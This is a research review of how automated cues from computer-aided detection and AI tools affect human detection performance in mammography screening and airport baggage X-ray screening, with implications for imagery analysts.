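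Late advice can work better when people engage with it. *Thinking Twice* (2026) reports an experiment with 130 people on a task without imagery. Those who answered first and then consulted a generative AI did better than those who used it throughout or not at all. They also made more use of prompts once they had access to the AI.

### Does a promised second check make the first look careless?

A searcher who knows that marks will follow may put less effort into the first look. Any additional misses should be mainly of unmarked targets, since the marks give the searcher another chance to find the marked ones.

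In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) had 52 untrained people search 100 synthetic images for clusters of calcium specks, with and without the software. When the software's marks were due to appear after the first look, people covered less of the image in that look. They found many more of the marked clusters and not significantly fewer of the unmarked ones.

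Kunar answers the objection by noting that students missed fewer cancers overall with late boxes than with early ones. This result favors late boxes, but it does not show that the first look was as careful as a search without software. If students had fully searched the images without a box before learning that there was none, they should have missed fewer cancers on them than students who knew from the start. The experiment found no clear difference. Students may have searched less carefully at first, or found a cancer and then withdrawn their answer when no box appeared.

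Du-Crow and colleagues made the more direct comparison, which suggests that any loss is modest. But even a small loss could matter when the software leaves many targets unmarked, and people may have more incentive to search less carefully on the first look during a long working day than in a short experiment.

### Marks on request

Showing marks only on request is meant to reduce decision errors, in which a person looks at a target but dismisses it. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, readers clicked on a suspicious place, and the software showed an outline and a score if it had detected something there. It showed no marks in places the readers hadn't clicked.

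Four screening radiologists and five other trained readers each read 120 cases with and without this help. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. At false alarm rates of up to 10%, the average hit rate was 25.1% without the help and 34.8% with it. Reading time rose only slightly, from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds per case. Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, who improved from 25.2% to 39.2%, while the radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%.

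Readers never opened about half of the 546 false marks, which spared them many distractions. On average, they also left five of the 41 correct marks unopened. The researchers conclude that readers overlooked few of the cancers and misjudged many more. The researchers also averaged each reader's unaided scores with the software's scores. This gave the radiologists a hit rate of 32.7%, slightly better than they achieved using the marks, perhaps because the radiologists had not yet learned how much weight to give the marks.

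*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared marks shown on request with ordinary second-reader marks. Nine radiologists and three trainees twice read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer. On an accuracy scale limited to low false alarm rates, readers scored 0.57 without software and 0.62 with marks on request, while ordinary marks made no difference.

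However, only the marks shown on request came with a score, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, so this extra information, and not just the timing, may account for some of their advantage.

Kunar cites a 2020 study by Drew, Guthrie and Reback in which clicking for advice also reduced the harm from wrong cues, even though only 10% of images contained targets. Participants in that study earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to use the advice. Kunar's students had no such incentive, and their optional boxes could appear anywhere in the image, whereas the advice in the 2020 study was about one place.

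Marks shown on request seem best suited to helping an imagery analyst identify an ambiguous object that the analyst has already noticed. In a broad search, the analyst may never look at the target and so never ask about it.

### Filtering and ranking images before anyone looks

Besides saving time, filtering makes targets more common among the images a person sees. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes the same effect in medicine, where disease is much more common in images that looked suspicious at a first screening. People should therefore miss fewer of the targets that pass the filter, though they may also raise more false alarms.

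Expectations alone can change how long people look at an image. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 radiologists and 30 chest radiographs. The share of abnormal radiographs was always half, but the researchers told readers it was 30%, 50% or 73%. Readers spent 8–10 seconds on each normal image when told 30% and 17–18 seconds when told 73%. However, *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a 2016 set of conference abstracts, describes earlier chest studies in which readers looked longer but their accuracy did not change.

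The gain in attention has to outweigh the targets lost to the filter. In the example above, the filter raises prevalence from 1% to 7.5%. Based on the miss rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found, a person might find about 82% of the remaining targets instead of 70%. But 82% of 80 targets is about 66, slightly fewer than the 70 found without a filter, though in about a ninth of the time. A looser filter that passed 94 targets and 2,715 empty images would raise prevalence to 3.3%, and the person might find about 72 targets in 23 hours. These are rough estimates, but they show why a filter needs a much looser cut-off than a mark.

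A filter's misses are also hard to count. *DEMUN* (2026) describes software that searched four million scanned library pages for musical notation. It kept about 100,000 pages, of which about 1,500 contained music. To count the misses exactly, someone would have to check all the discarded pages. The researchers instead retrained the filter from different random starting points and found that each new version missed 1–2% of the known music pages. The true miss rate could be much higher, because this method cannot detect pages that every version misses. If the filter had missed 100 pages, a person checking discarded pages at random would have to look through about 39,000 to find one.

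People who see only flagged items can still remove false alarms. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained people caught many false matches made by commercial face-recognition programs. The number they caught varied between programs with similar error rates, so a program's accuracy does not fully predict how well it will work with a reviewer.

Software can also assess each image first and still pass every one to a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, an AI and human first readers had almost the same hit rate, about 84%. After the second reader's decision, the hit rate was 90.7% when the first reader was human but 85.2% when it was the AI. The AI had raised nearly twice as many false alarms, so second readers may have taken its correct alarms less seriously.

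Ranking images by score also keeps every image available, but a person who stops partway down the list in effect filters out the rest. In the example, the first 1,070 images contain 80 targets, the next 1,739 contain 14 and the last 7,191 contain six. Prevalence falls from 7.5% in the first group to less than 0.1% in the last, so the low-prevalence effect should be strongest for the targets the software misses. Breast-screening trials that sort mammograms by score test such systems in practice. An experiment to isolate the effect of ranking would have to compare how often people find the same low-scoring targets in ranked and in random order.

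## Radiologists reading test sets where the software missed cancers

Experiments in which students search for pasted-in cancers can show that cues change how people search, but radiologists have years of training, and real software makes mistakes that no experimenter chose. The 50 readers in the British trial mentioned earlier were 30 radiologists, 15 specially trained radiographers and five breast clinicians. They read each case with and without a commercial program's marks and decided whether to recall the patient for further tests. When they had the program, they were supposed to study the films first and then look at its marks on a paper copy.

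Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers when they worked without the program's marks and 24.2% when they worked with them. Of the 741 misses without marks, 314 were of cancers that the program had marked correctly. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, calculated that readers who accepted all of those marks and kept all their other correct decisions would have missed only 14.3% of the cancers. In practice, readers who saw the marks missed 12.4% of the correctly marked cancers, down from 14.0%, and 59.4% of the other cancers, up from 57.1%. Both changes could be due to chance.

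The marks had a clearer effect on normal cases. When the program marked nothing on these cases, the readers' false alarm rate fell from 15.5% to 9.7%, which suggests that the absence of marks reassured them. This reassurance might also make them miss cancers, but the trial could hardly test this because each set of 60 cases had only one or two cancers without any mark.

### A test set full of missed cancers

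For their 2004 study, Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive, half of them cancers. The program had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9. It had missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with a quarter in the trial. The researchers kept the size of the set and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the trial so that readers would assume the new cases were similar. Twenty people who had taken part in the trial then read the new cases once, with the program's marks.

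The readers found only 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the marks or unusually hard images had caused the low rate, so they added an unplanned comparison in which they asked 19 other professionals to read the same cases without marks.

| Type of case | Cases | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | | | |
| Correctly marked cancers | 10 | 90% | 81% |
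| Miscued cancers | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers in unmarked cases | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| All cancers | 30 | 68% | 52% |
| **False alarm rate** | | | |
| Normal cases with false marks | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Normal cases without marks | 18 | 12% | 6% |

The differences for correctly marked cancers and for normal cases with false marks could be due to chance. The others were statistically significant.

Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the mammograms. Six senior readers from the second group looked at all 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and some readers could not see certain cancers even with a magnifying glass. Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers as probably undetectable. For the remaining 24, the hit rate was 73% without marks and 61% with them. The rates without and with marks were 67% and 55% for miscued cancers, and 54% and 33% for cancers in unmarked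 cases. The six excluded cancers had lowered both groups' scores, but they did not account for the gap between them.

Readers seem not to have noticed how badly the program was doing. Only 10 of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Eight of those thought the new set had no more cancers than the earlier ones, and five found the marks more useful than before, because they thought there were fewer distracting ones.

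### Did the marks cause the misses?

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second reading only after seeing the results of the first. Judging by qualifications, the group with marks looked at least as strong, since 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the other group. Yet it also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That gap may be due to chance, but it could also mean that these 20 readers were more reluctant to recall anyone.

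Signal detection theory can show how much of the result such reluctance would explain. Suppose the group with marks had the same d′ as the other group, but a criterion just strict enough to lower a hit rate of 90% to 81%. With the six doubtful cancers left out, the same shift would lower the hit rate from 67% to 51% for miscued cancers and from 54% to 38% for cancers in unmarked cases. It would also lower the false alarm rate in unmarked normal cases from 12% to 6%. The actual figures were 55%, 33% and 6%. A generally stricter criterion would therefore have produced nearly the whole pattern, leaving the absence of marks to explain only about 5 points of the 21-point gap for cancers in unmarked cases, or about 10 of 25 points with all nine unmarked cancers included.

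The software could have made readers stricter in general, for instance if they dismissed doubtful signs because they expected it to mark anything important. One way to check would be to compare the two groups' performance without marks in the original trial, which included all 20 readers from the first group and 11 from the second. Alberdi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The result for unmarked cancers also rests on very few images. Only five remain after the doubtful ones are excluded, and one of these, which 16 of the 20 readers recalled, accounts for about half of the hits in the group with marks. The study is good evidence that readers with software can miss many cancers that others find, but it does not reliably measure how many of those misses the software causes.

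### Careless search or reasonable doubt

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues thought that the absence of marks from the software had probably made readers search less carefully at least some of the time. A year later, they wrote that they had found no evidence of this in the trial or the follow-up. But they had some evidence for their other explanation, that readers dismissed ambiguous signs because the software had not marked them. Members of the team had watched readers for about a month, in the trial and in everyday screening, and saw some of them use the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient.

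The trial's figures allow a rough check on whether it was rational to use the absence of marks in this way. About four in five normal cases had at least one false mark, so a mark anywhere in a case raised the odds of cancer by only 10–20%. The absence of any mark cut the odds by a factor of two to three. By the formulae given earlier, readers with a d′ of about 1.2, roughly what both groups achieved on unmarked cases, should make their criterion 0.6 to 0.9 stricter when a case has no marks. The group reading with the software was only about 0.46 stricter on these cases than the group reading without it.

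So even if the absence of a cue caused the entire difference, readers did not overreact to it. But the calculation assumes that the program's errors are independent of the readers'. Because both tend to miss the same cancers, the absence of a cue is weaker evidence about a hard-to-detect cancer, and the ideal shift is smaller.

Readers' experience in the trial was also a poor guide to the new set, where 33% of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with between 8% and 25% in the trial's sets. Even a careful reader who relied on that experience would have been too confident that an unmarked case was normal.

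### The same readers with and without marks

Comparing readers with themselves removes the doubt about mismatched groups. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) did this in *CAD in mammography*, using the places that readers in the original trial had marked on their report forms. They focused on 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert had identified 82 cancerous areas in these cases, and the program had correctly marked 48 of them.

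With the program, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a correctly marked area suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to judge one of the other areas suspicious. Both effects were statistically significant. By the break-even condition, the program would have needed to mark about 65% of the areas for the gain to outweigh the loss. It marked 59%. The marks changed readers' judgments, but the gain and loss nearly cancelled out, leaving an average loss of 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

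In the same analysis, about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a patient with one of these cancers were based on the wrong part of the image. There were 196 such recalls with the program and 196 without it. Like the accidental hits in Kunar and colleagues' experiments, they count as correct if researchers score only the decision about the patient. An analyst who reported the wrong building in a satellite scene would likewise get credit under a simple "target present" score.

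A second study with the same readers in both conditions found a larger drop in hit rate. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software, in sessions six months apart. With the software, the hit rate for unmarked cancers that came to light within a year fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. For marked ones it barely changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%. Across the two studies, the hit rate for unmarked cancers fell by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, a more believable range than the 21-point difference between Alberdi and colleagues' two groups.

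Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the quality of the marks in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms from 120 cases, first without marks and then with four kinds of marking. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the masses and calcium clusters, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. Marks with the higher hit rate and fewer false marks improved the radiologists' overall accuracy. As the marks got worse, the radiologists performed worse and missed more abnormalities in the areas without marks.

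This pattern is harder to defend as a sensible response to the absence of marks. Software that finds only half of the targets gives people little reason to search unmarked areas less carefully, so the radiologists should have relied less on the absence of marks as the marking got worse. But they may not have known how accurate each kind of marking was, and the extra false marks may have taken up their attention.

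*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) gives some support to the idea that marks distract readers. One radiologist ignored every marked region and reported only abnormalities elsewhere, finding 43–60% of them, compared with 76% when the images had no marks. Part of this gap may be because the 76% covers all the abnormalities, while the lower figures cover only the unmarked ones, which may have been harder to find. The radiologist also found fewer unmarked abnormalities with 2 false marks per image than with 0.5, and that comparison does not have this problem. The study had only one reader, so the finding needs repeating.

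### Did the best readers lose most?

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for differences between readers in the original trial. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks, and a reader's ability as their hit rate minus their false alarm rate, also without marks. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the chance of a hit from both measures, and used the result to divide readers and cancers into groups.

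With the program's marks, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers than without them (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most able readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7). The program had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones. Correct marks may have helped the weaker readers notice cancers they would have overlooked, while the lack of a mark may have led the best readers to dismiss difficult cancers they would otherwise have reported.

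There are several reasons to be cautious about the second half of that reading:

- The researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing where the model placed the gains and losses. This tends to exaggerate the difference between groups, and they call the analysis exploratory.
- Six readers and 15 cancers make only 90 decisions, so the loss amounts to about 13 of them.
- Some of the six may have ranked highest partly because they were lucky when reading without marks. They found 40% of the harder cancers on that occasion, compared with 29% for everyone else, and a fall of 14.5 points would take them to about the level of the others. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck explains much, because ability and hit rate were only weakly related.
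- When the researchers repeated the check separately for cancers the program had caught and cancers it had missed, neither group showed a significant effect.

The 2008 analysis ranked readers by their performance both with and without marks, which avoids most of the problem with luck. It still estimated a loss for the best 10–20% of readers, but this was on areas that the program had marked correctly, so a missing mark cannot be the cause. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract these readers, or that frequent false marks may have led them to distrust a mark on a doubtful sign. The analysis also found that correct marks helped less able readers, mostly with moderately difficult areas. The evidence that marks help weaker readers is therefore better than the evidence that they harm stronger ones. An organisation would be unwise to withhold cues from its best imagery analysts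 on the basis of 13 decisions about mammograms.

### Correct marks that readers dismissed

Radiologists can also dismiss a cancer that the software has correctly marked. Nishikawa and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested how well radiologists use the software's marks on cancers that screening had missed. Eight radiologists read 300 cases, which included 69 such cancers, and rated each case before and after checking the marks.

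The radiologists' hit rate rose from 55% to 61%, according to Health Imaging's *AJR*, and the number of women they recalled rose from 76 to 86. On average, each radiologist had overlooked 13 cancers that the software had marked. After seeing the marks, the radiologist accepted 3.75 of these and dismissed the other 9.25, or 71%. This figure excludes correct marks on cancers the radiologist had already found, since those marks could not have added anything.

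The set also had about 600 false marks, about 46 for every marked cancer that a radiologist had overlooked. With so many false marks, people can easily start to treat the next one as false too. The cancers were also hard to recognise. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD* reports that radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the software marked only one of the two X-ray views that showed the cancer. A single mark may have seemed less convincing, but these cancers were often subtle anyway.

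Cancers are far rarer in ordinary screening than in test sets, so radiologists get little chance to learn that the marks are worth checking. Nishikawa and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who accepts only a third of the useful marks may have to read several thousand mammograms before seeing any benefit. Less experienced radiologists relied on the marks more, dismissed fewer correct ones and gained more from them.

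### Deep-learning tools

The programs in these studies are old. Modern deep-learning tools make fewer errors, so people may be more likely to follow them when they are wrong. The usual evidence for this is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

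| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than not after a wrong suggestion. The experiment provides little evidence about missing marks, because every mammogram came with an explicit answer. A wrong suggestion was therefore closer to a label reading "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Present" than to no mark at all. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

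*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested more directly how readers handle cancers that the AI misses. Between 2024 and 2025, 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal cases that it had wrongly flagged. The readers found a median of 71% of the missed cancers without the AI and 39% with it. They also moved their eyes around these images slightly less when they had the AI.

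A loss of 32 points is far larger than the 4 to 7 points in the older studies of the same readers. Readers may have trusted the better software more, but the results for the 14 normal cases it wrongly flagged suggest that the loss also had another cause. Readers gave false alarms on 79% of these cases without the AI and 61% with it. If the false marks had persuaded them, the rate should have gone up. Instead, as in the 2004 study, readers using the software seem to have become more reluctant to recall patients in general. A criterion strict enough to lower the false alarm rate from 79% to 61% would by itself have cut the hit rate on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, leaving some 12 points of the loss attributable to the AI's failure to mark them. This division is rough because the figures are medians and the normal and cancer cases were different images.

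False alarms by AI sometimes persuade people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms when the cause was a coarse, harmless calcium deposit, which they could easily identify, but only 21% when it was a benign mass. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes breast imaging research in which explanations from the software helped less experienced readers most, but could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

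The readers in Taib and colleagues' study knew mammograms well but had little experience of working with AI. With longer use, they might learn where the tool tends to fail. They might also learn that the cases it leaves unmarked are nearly always free of cancer. Readers in the British trial had apparently learned this before they read a test set in which a third of the unmarked cases were cancers.

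## Airport screeners working with automated explosives detection

Unlike radiologists, airport staff can resolve a doubtful mark immediately by opening the bag. Airports can therefore choose how much of the decision to leave to the screener.

An explosives detection system for cabin bags draws a red frame on the X-ray image around any area that might contain explosives. The frame is most useful for bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic lump. A complete bomb also has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and wires, and screeners learn to recognise these parts in training.

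Airports handle the alarms in two ways. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener examines the framed area and decides whether the bag needs a further search. In an automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to a second officer, who tests it for traces of explosives or searches it by hand. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports that airports in most countries use the automated decision. Some countries let screeners judge the alarms so that fewer bags are searched.

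Wrong marks can badly disrupt the search of a bag. In 2005, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in greyscale X-ray images, with software that marked possible knives. According to Huegli and colleagues, the marks helped, especially when they were reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the software marked something else. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, also had people look for knives, showing each image for 0.25 to 3 seconds. Marks improved detection when the software was right 90% of the time, but not when it was right only 60% of the time.

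Professional screeners may depend less on automated cues than novices do. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students with software that detects guns and knives. The software improved the students' d′ but not the screeners'. Yet the screeners agreed with it more often than the students did, whether or not it raised an alarm. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that screeners used the software to confirm their own decisions. But the screeners were also right more often than the students, which would itself make them agree more often with software that was mostly correct.

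### Correct alarms that screeners dismiss

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared on-screen resolution and automated decision with screening without automated explosives detection, using screeners from two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the system improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job found more of both with the system. Automated decision gave better detection than on-screen resolution, with slightly more false alarms.

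Hügli (spelled Huegli in the other airport studies), Merks and Schwaninger (2020) examined why resolving alarms on screen did worse in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. They had 122 screeners judge alarms on screen from three simulated systems. The first resembled the systems then in use. The second raised fewer alarms. The third was like the first, but airports would switch it on for only a quarter of bags.

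| System | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Alarmed bags that screeners reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

In each case, screeners reported a share of alarmed bags close to the share that contained an explosive. Perfect judgement could produce this match, but so could accepting alarms at random in the right proportion. The screeners' performance was between the two. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, but with the first system they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives.

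Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect. The link between compliance and positive predictive value is weak evidence for it, because anyone who rejects most false alarms will accept a smaller share of all alarms when more of them are false. A better test is whether screeners dismiss more correct alarms when the system gives more false ones. CASRA reports that they dismissed correct alarms especially often with the first system, which fits the cry-wolf explanation. They had less trouble with complete bombs, finding 79–88% of them across the three systems, and they found most by eye even when using the system with a 21% hit rate.

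### Bombs inside electronic devices

A laptop or speakerphone can hide the wires and other parts that reveal a bomb. In 2022, Huegli and colleagues tested how well screeners use automated detection alarms when a device hides these parts. They put every bomb, gun and knife inside an electronic device and randomly assigned 98 screeners to three groups. One group saw the devices in separate trays without a detection system. Another saw them in trays with the system's alarms, and the third saw them inside packed bags with the alarms.

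Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. X-ray experts had drawn the red frames by hand to simulate a system with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. The researchers told the screeners these rates and gave them 56 practice images with feedback.

| Screener's response | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed a correct alarm | 42% | 54% |
| Accepted a false alarm | 13% | 8% |
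| Missed a bomb without an alarm | 60% | 82% |
| Reported a target in an unmarked, target-free image | 9% | 3% |

At these rates, screeners found about 54% of all the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, while the system alone marked 75%. Screeners with the system found more of the bombs in trays than the group without it, so the alarms did help. But an airport that searched every alarmed item would have found far more.

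The design gave screeners some reason to dismiss so many correct alarms. All 34 false alarms occurred on the 48 images that showed a harmless electronic device, and none on the 288 images without one. The system therefore marked 71% of harmless devices with a frame, compared with 75% of devices with a bomb. Among devices that contained either a bomb or nothing dangerous, the chance of a bomb was 26% with a frame and 22% without. A screener who could see that the image showed a laptop therefore learned very little more from the frame.

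The system's overall false alarm rate of 9% doesn't show this because most of the images contained no electronics. At a real checkpoint, false alarms may be spread over a wider range of objects. An alarm on a laptop would then be stronger evidence of a bomb, and dismissing it would be a worse mistake. The experiment shows how many detections are lost when screeners can overrule the alarms, but it is weaker evidence that they judged the alarms irrationally.

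Screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire had no significant relationship with either compliance or reliance, so asking them how much they trust the system would not reveal which of them dismiss alarms.

### Bombs without an alarm

Huegli and colleagues attribute the high miss rates for unalarmed bombs to over-reliance on the system, but those bombs may have been hard to see. The group without the system saw the same kinds of devices in trays. Its results could settle the question, but the paper does not report them separately for those four bombs.

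The overall results set a rough limit on the harm. The group with the system found 54% of the bombs, and the group without it found fewer, so the second group missed more than 46%. If the four unalarmed bombs were of average difficulty, the lack of an alarm accounts for less than 14 points of the 60% miss rate. The harm could be greater if those bombs were unusually easy to see, and there could be none if they were unusually hard.

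There is even less to compare for devices left in bags, because no group saw them without the system. The miss rate may have risen from 60% to 82% because screeners rely more on the system when the task is harder, as the researchers believe, or just because a bomb is hard to see in a packed bag. Screeners also became less likely to report the bombs that did have an alarm. Each condition had only four bombs without an alarm, so one unusually well-hidden bomb could change the miss rate a lot, however many screeners looked at it.

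A later experiment had more favourable results. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues analysed data from 99 screeners who searched for 64 bombs that were not built into electronic devices. The detection system gave a correct alarm for 48 of the bombs (75%), and the screeners found 90–93% of all 64. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60–72% of the 16 bombs without one. Evidently, these screeners kept searching when there was no alarm. The researchers had excluded seven people with unusually low detection rates, so these figures are slightly too high, but the difference from the 2022 results is still large.

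Automation helps screeners less when they can already recognise the target. Screeners also add less when the software is very accurate, as Zhou (2026) found in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, which tested 18 graduate students in a simulated subway checkpoint. When the software was right 70% of the time and gave a simple "danger" or "safe" message, people and software together had a d′ about 70% higher than the software alone. The advantage fell to 41% when the software was right 80% of the time, and to 11% at 90%. With a four-level alarm and the most accurate software, people using the software did worse than the software alone. Each group had only six people, and Zhou excluded one participant who was less accurate than the software, which would tend to make the combination look better.

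### Knives beside a false explosives alarm

Explosives detection systems are not designed to detect knives, so an alarm on a harmless object should give a screener no information about whether the bag also contains a knife. In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested whether such an alarm still makes the knife harder to find. The screeners judged 534 images, including 32 with a knife and 32 with a gun. Every group received 32 false alarms, but their placement differed between groups.

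| Group | Wrong alarms on target-free bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in the two groups with miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than those with false alarms only. Miscues had less effect on the detection of guns, which are easier to recognise. The group with both kinds of error found significantly fewer guns, but the group with miscues only did not. Screeners had to click on the object they reported, which rules out the accidental hits that may have hidden some misses in Kunar and colleagues' experiments.

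The 8-point loss is an average over all the knives, including those in bags without an alarm. In the group with miscues only, half of the knives had a wrong alarm in the same bag. If the whole loss came from those knives, the detection rate for them fell by about 16 points. In the group with both kinds of error, only a quarter of the knives had such an alarm, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 32 points.

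Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who received only miscues learned to treat a wrong alarm as a sign that there was a weapon elsewhere. Screeners who received both kinds of error could not learn this, because half of their wrong alarms were on harmless bags. The miscue-only group accepted fewer wrong alarms, which supports this explanation. Differences between the screeners in the two groups could also have contributed. Comparing each screener's results for knives with and without a miscue would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only the combined hit rate.

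Response times did not differ between the groups, so there is no direct sign that miscues made people stop searching after they dealt with the alarm. Stopping early in this way would resemble a subsequent-search miss, in which finding one target leads a person to miss another.

At real checkpoints, a false explosives alarm would fall on perhaps 10% of bags containing a knife, in line with these systems' false alarm rates, rather than on a quarter or a half. If the detection rate for those knives fell by 16 to 32 percentage points, screeners' overall miss rate for knives would rise by only about 2 to 3 points. The drop for those knives might be larger because weapons are rarer at real checkpoints, and people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

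The effect was smaller than in Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan's experiment, where students missed most knives when the software marked the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues suggest that their coloured images made knives easier to see. Their participants were also trained, and the alarms were for explosives rather than knives. In the earlier experiment, the software was meant to find knives, so a mark in one place implied that there was no knife elsewhere. For an imagery analyst, the closest parallel to the airport result would be a false aircraft detection that reduces the chance of noticing an unmarked missile launcher in the same scene.

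### The case for searching every alarmed bag

In all three of their studies, Huegli and colleagues recommend sending alarmed bags for a further search, at least when most alarms are false. The table gives a rough estimate of the benefits and drawbacks, based on the 2022 results. It assumes that the second officer finds every bomb in an alarmed bag and that screeners judge the unalarmed images as they did in the experiment.

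| Procedure | Bombs found | Target-free images that lead to a search |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in trays, screener judges alarms | 54% | 9% |
| Devices in trays, automatic search | 85% | 18% |
| Devices in bags, screener judges alarms | 39% | 4% |
| Devices in bags, automatic search | 80% | 13% |

Automatic search raises the share of bombs found by 31 to 41 percentage points, but adds about nine searches for every 100 harmless items. It also removes much of the disadvantage of leaving electronics in bags. Leaving them in speeds up the queue because passengers unpack faster and the machine has fewer separate items to scan.

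Nine extra searches per 100 items is a heavy burden when almost no bags contain a bomb. If one bag in a million did, staff would carry out about 230,000 extra searches for each additional bomb they found. The damage a bomb can do, and the value of deterring attackers, might justify this many searches. They would be harder to justify for a less dangerous target.

Staffing also limits how many bags airports can search. CASRA calls searching 20% of bags impractical, but cites computer simulations in which airports could search about 5% without extra staff. A less sensitive system is therefore worth considering. In the 2020 experiment, screeners using the system with an 86% hit rate dismissed about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. Even if they had found every bare explosive it missed, they would have found only about 57% in total. Automatically searching every bag flagged by the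 system with a 60% hit rate would find slightly more, and alarms would lead to only a quarter as many searches of harmless bags.

CASRA recommends clear instructions to search every alarmed bag when fewer than half of alarms are correct, which is the case at almost every checkpoint. To keep screeners alert, airports insert stored images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, and they send staff through with simulated weapons. Even with these tests, only 1–2% of images contain an explosive. If 1.5% do, and a system has a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, about 6% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.3%.

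Automatically searching every bag that triggers an alarm keeps screeners from dismissing alarms, but it doesn't help them find targets that trigger none. Screeners must still examine images without alarms carefully, and the rule could make this harder if they come to see bomb detection as the system's job. The rule should reduce the number of knives missed in bags with alarms if the second officer opens the bag. Testing only for traces of explosives would clear the bag without revealing the knife.

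Better procedures for judging alarms might preserve some of the advantage of resolving them on screen. In *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) evaluated a set procedure for resolving alarms and concluded that it could further improve screeners' d′ with 3D images. Such a procedure may be more relevant to imagery analysts than automatic search of alarmed bags, because analysts cannot open the suspicious object. They can order a sharper image or ask a colleague to check every mark, but neither gives as definite an answer as searching a bag.

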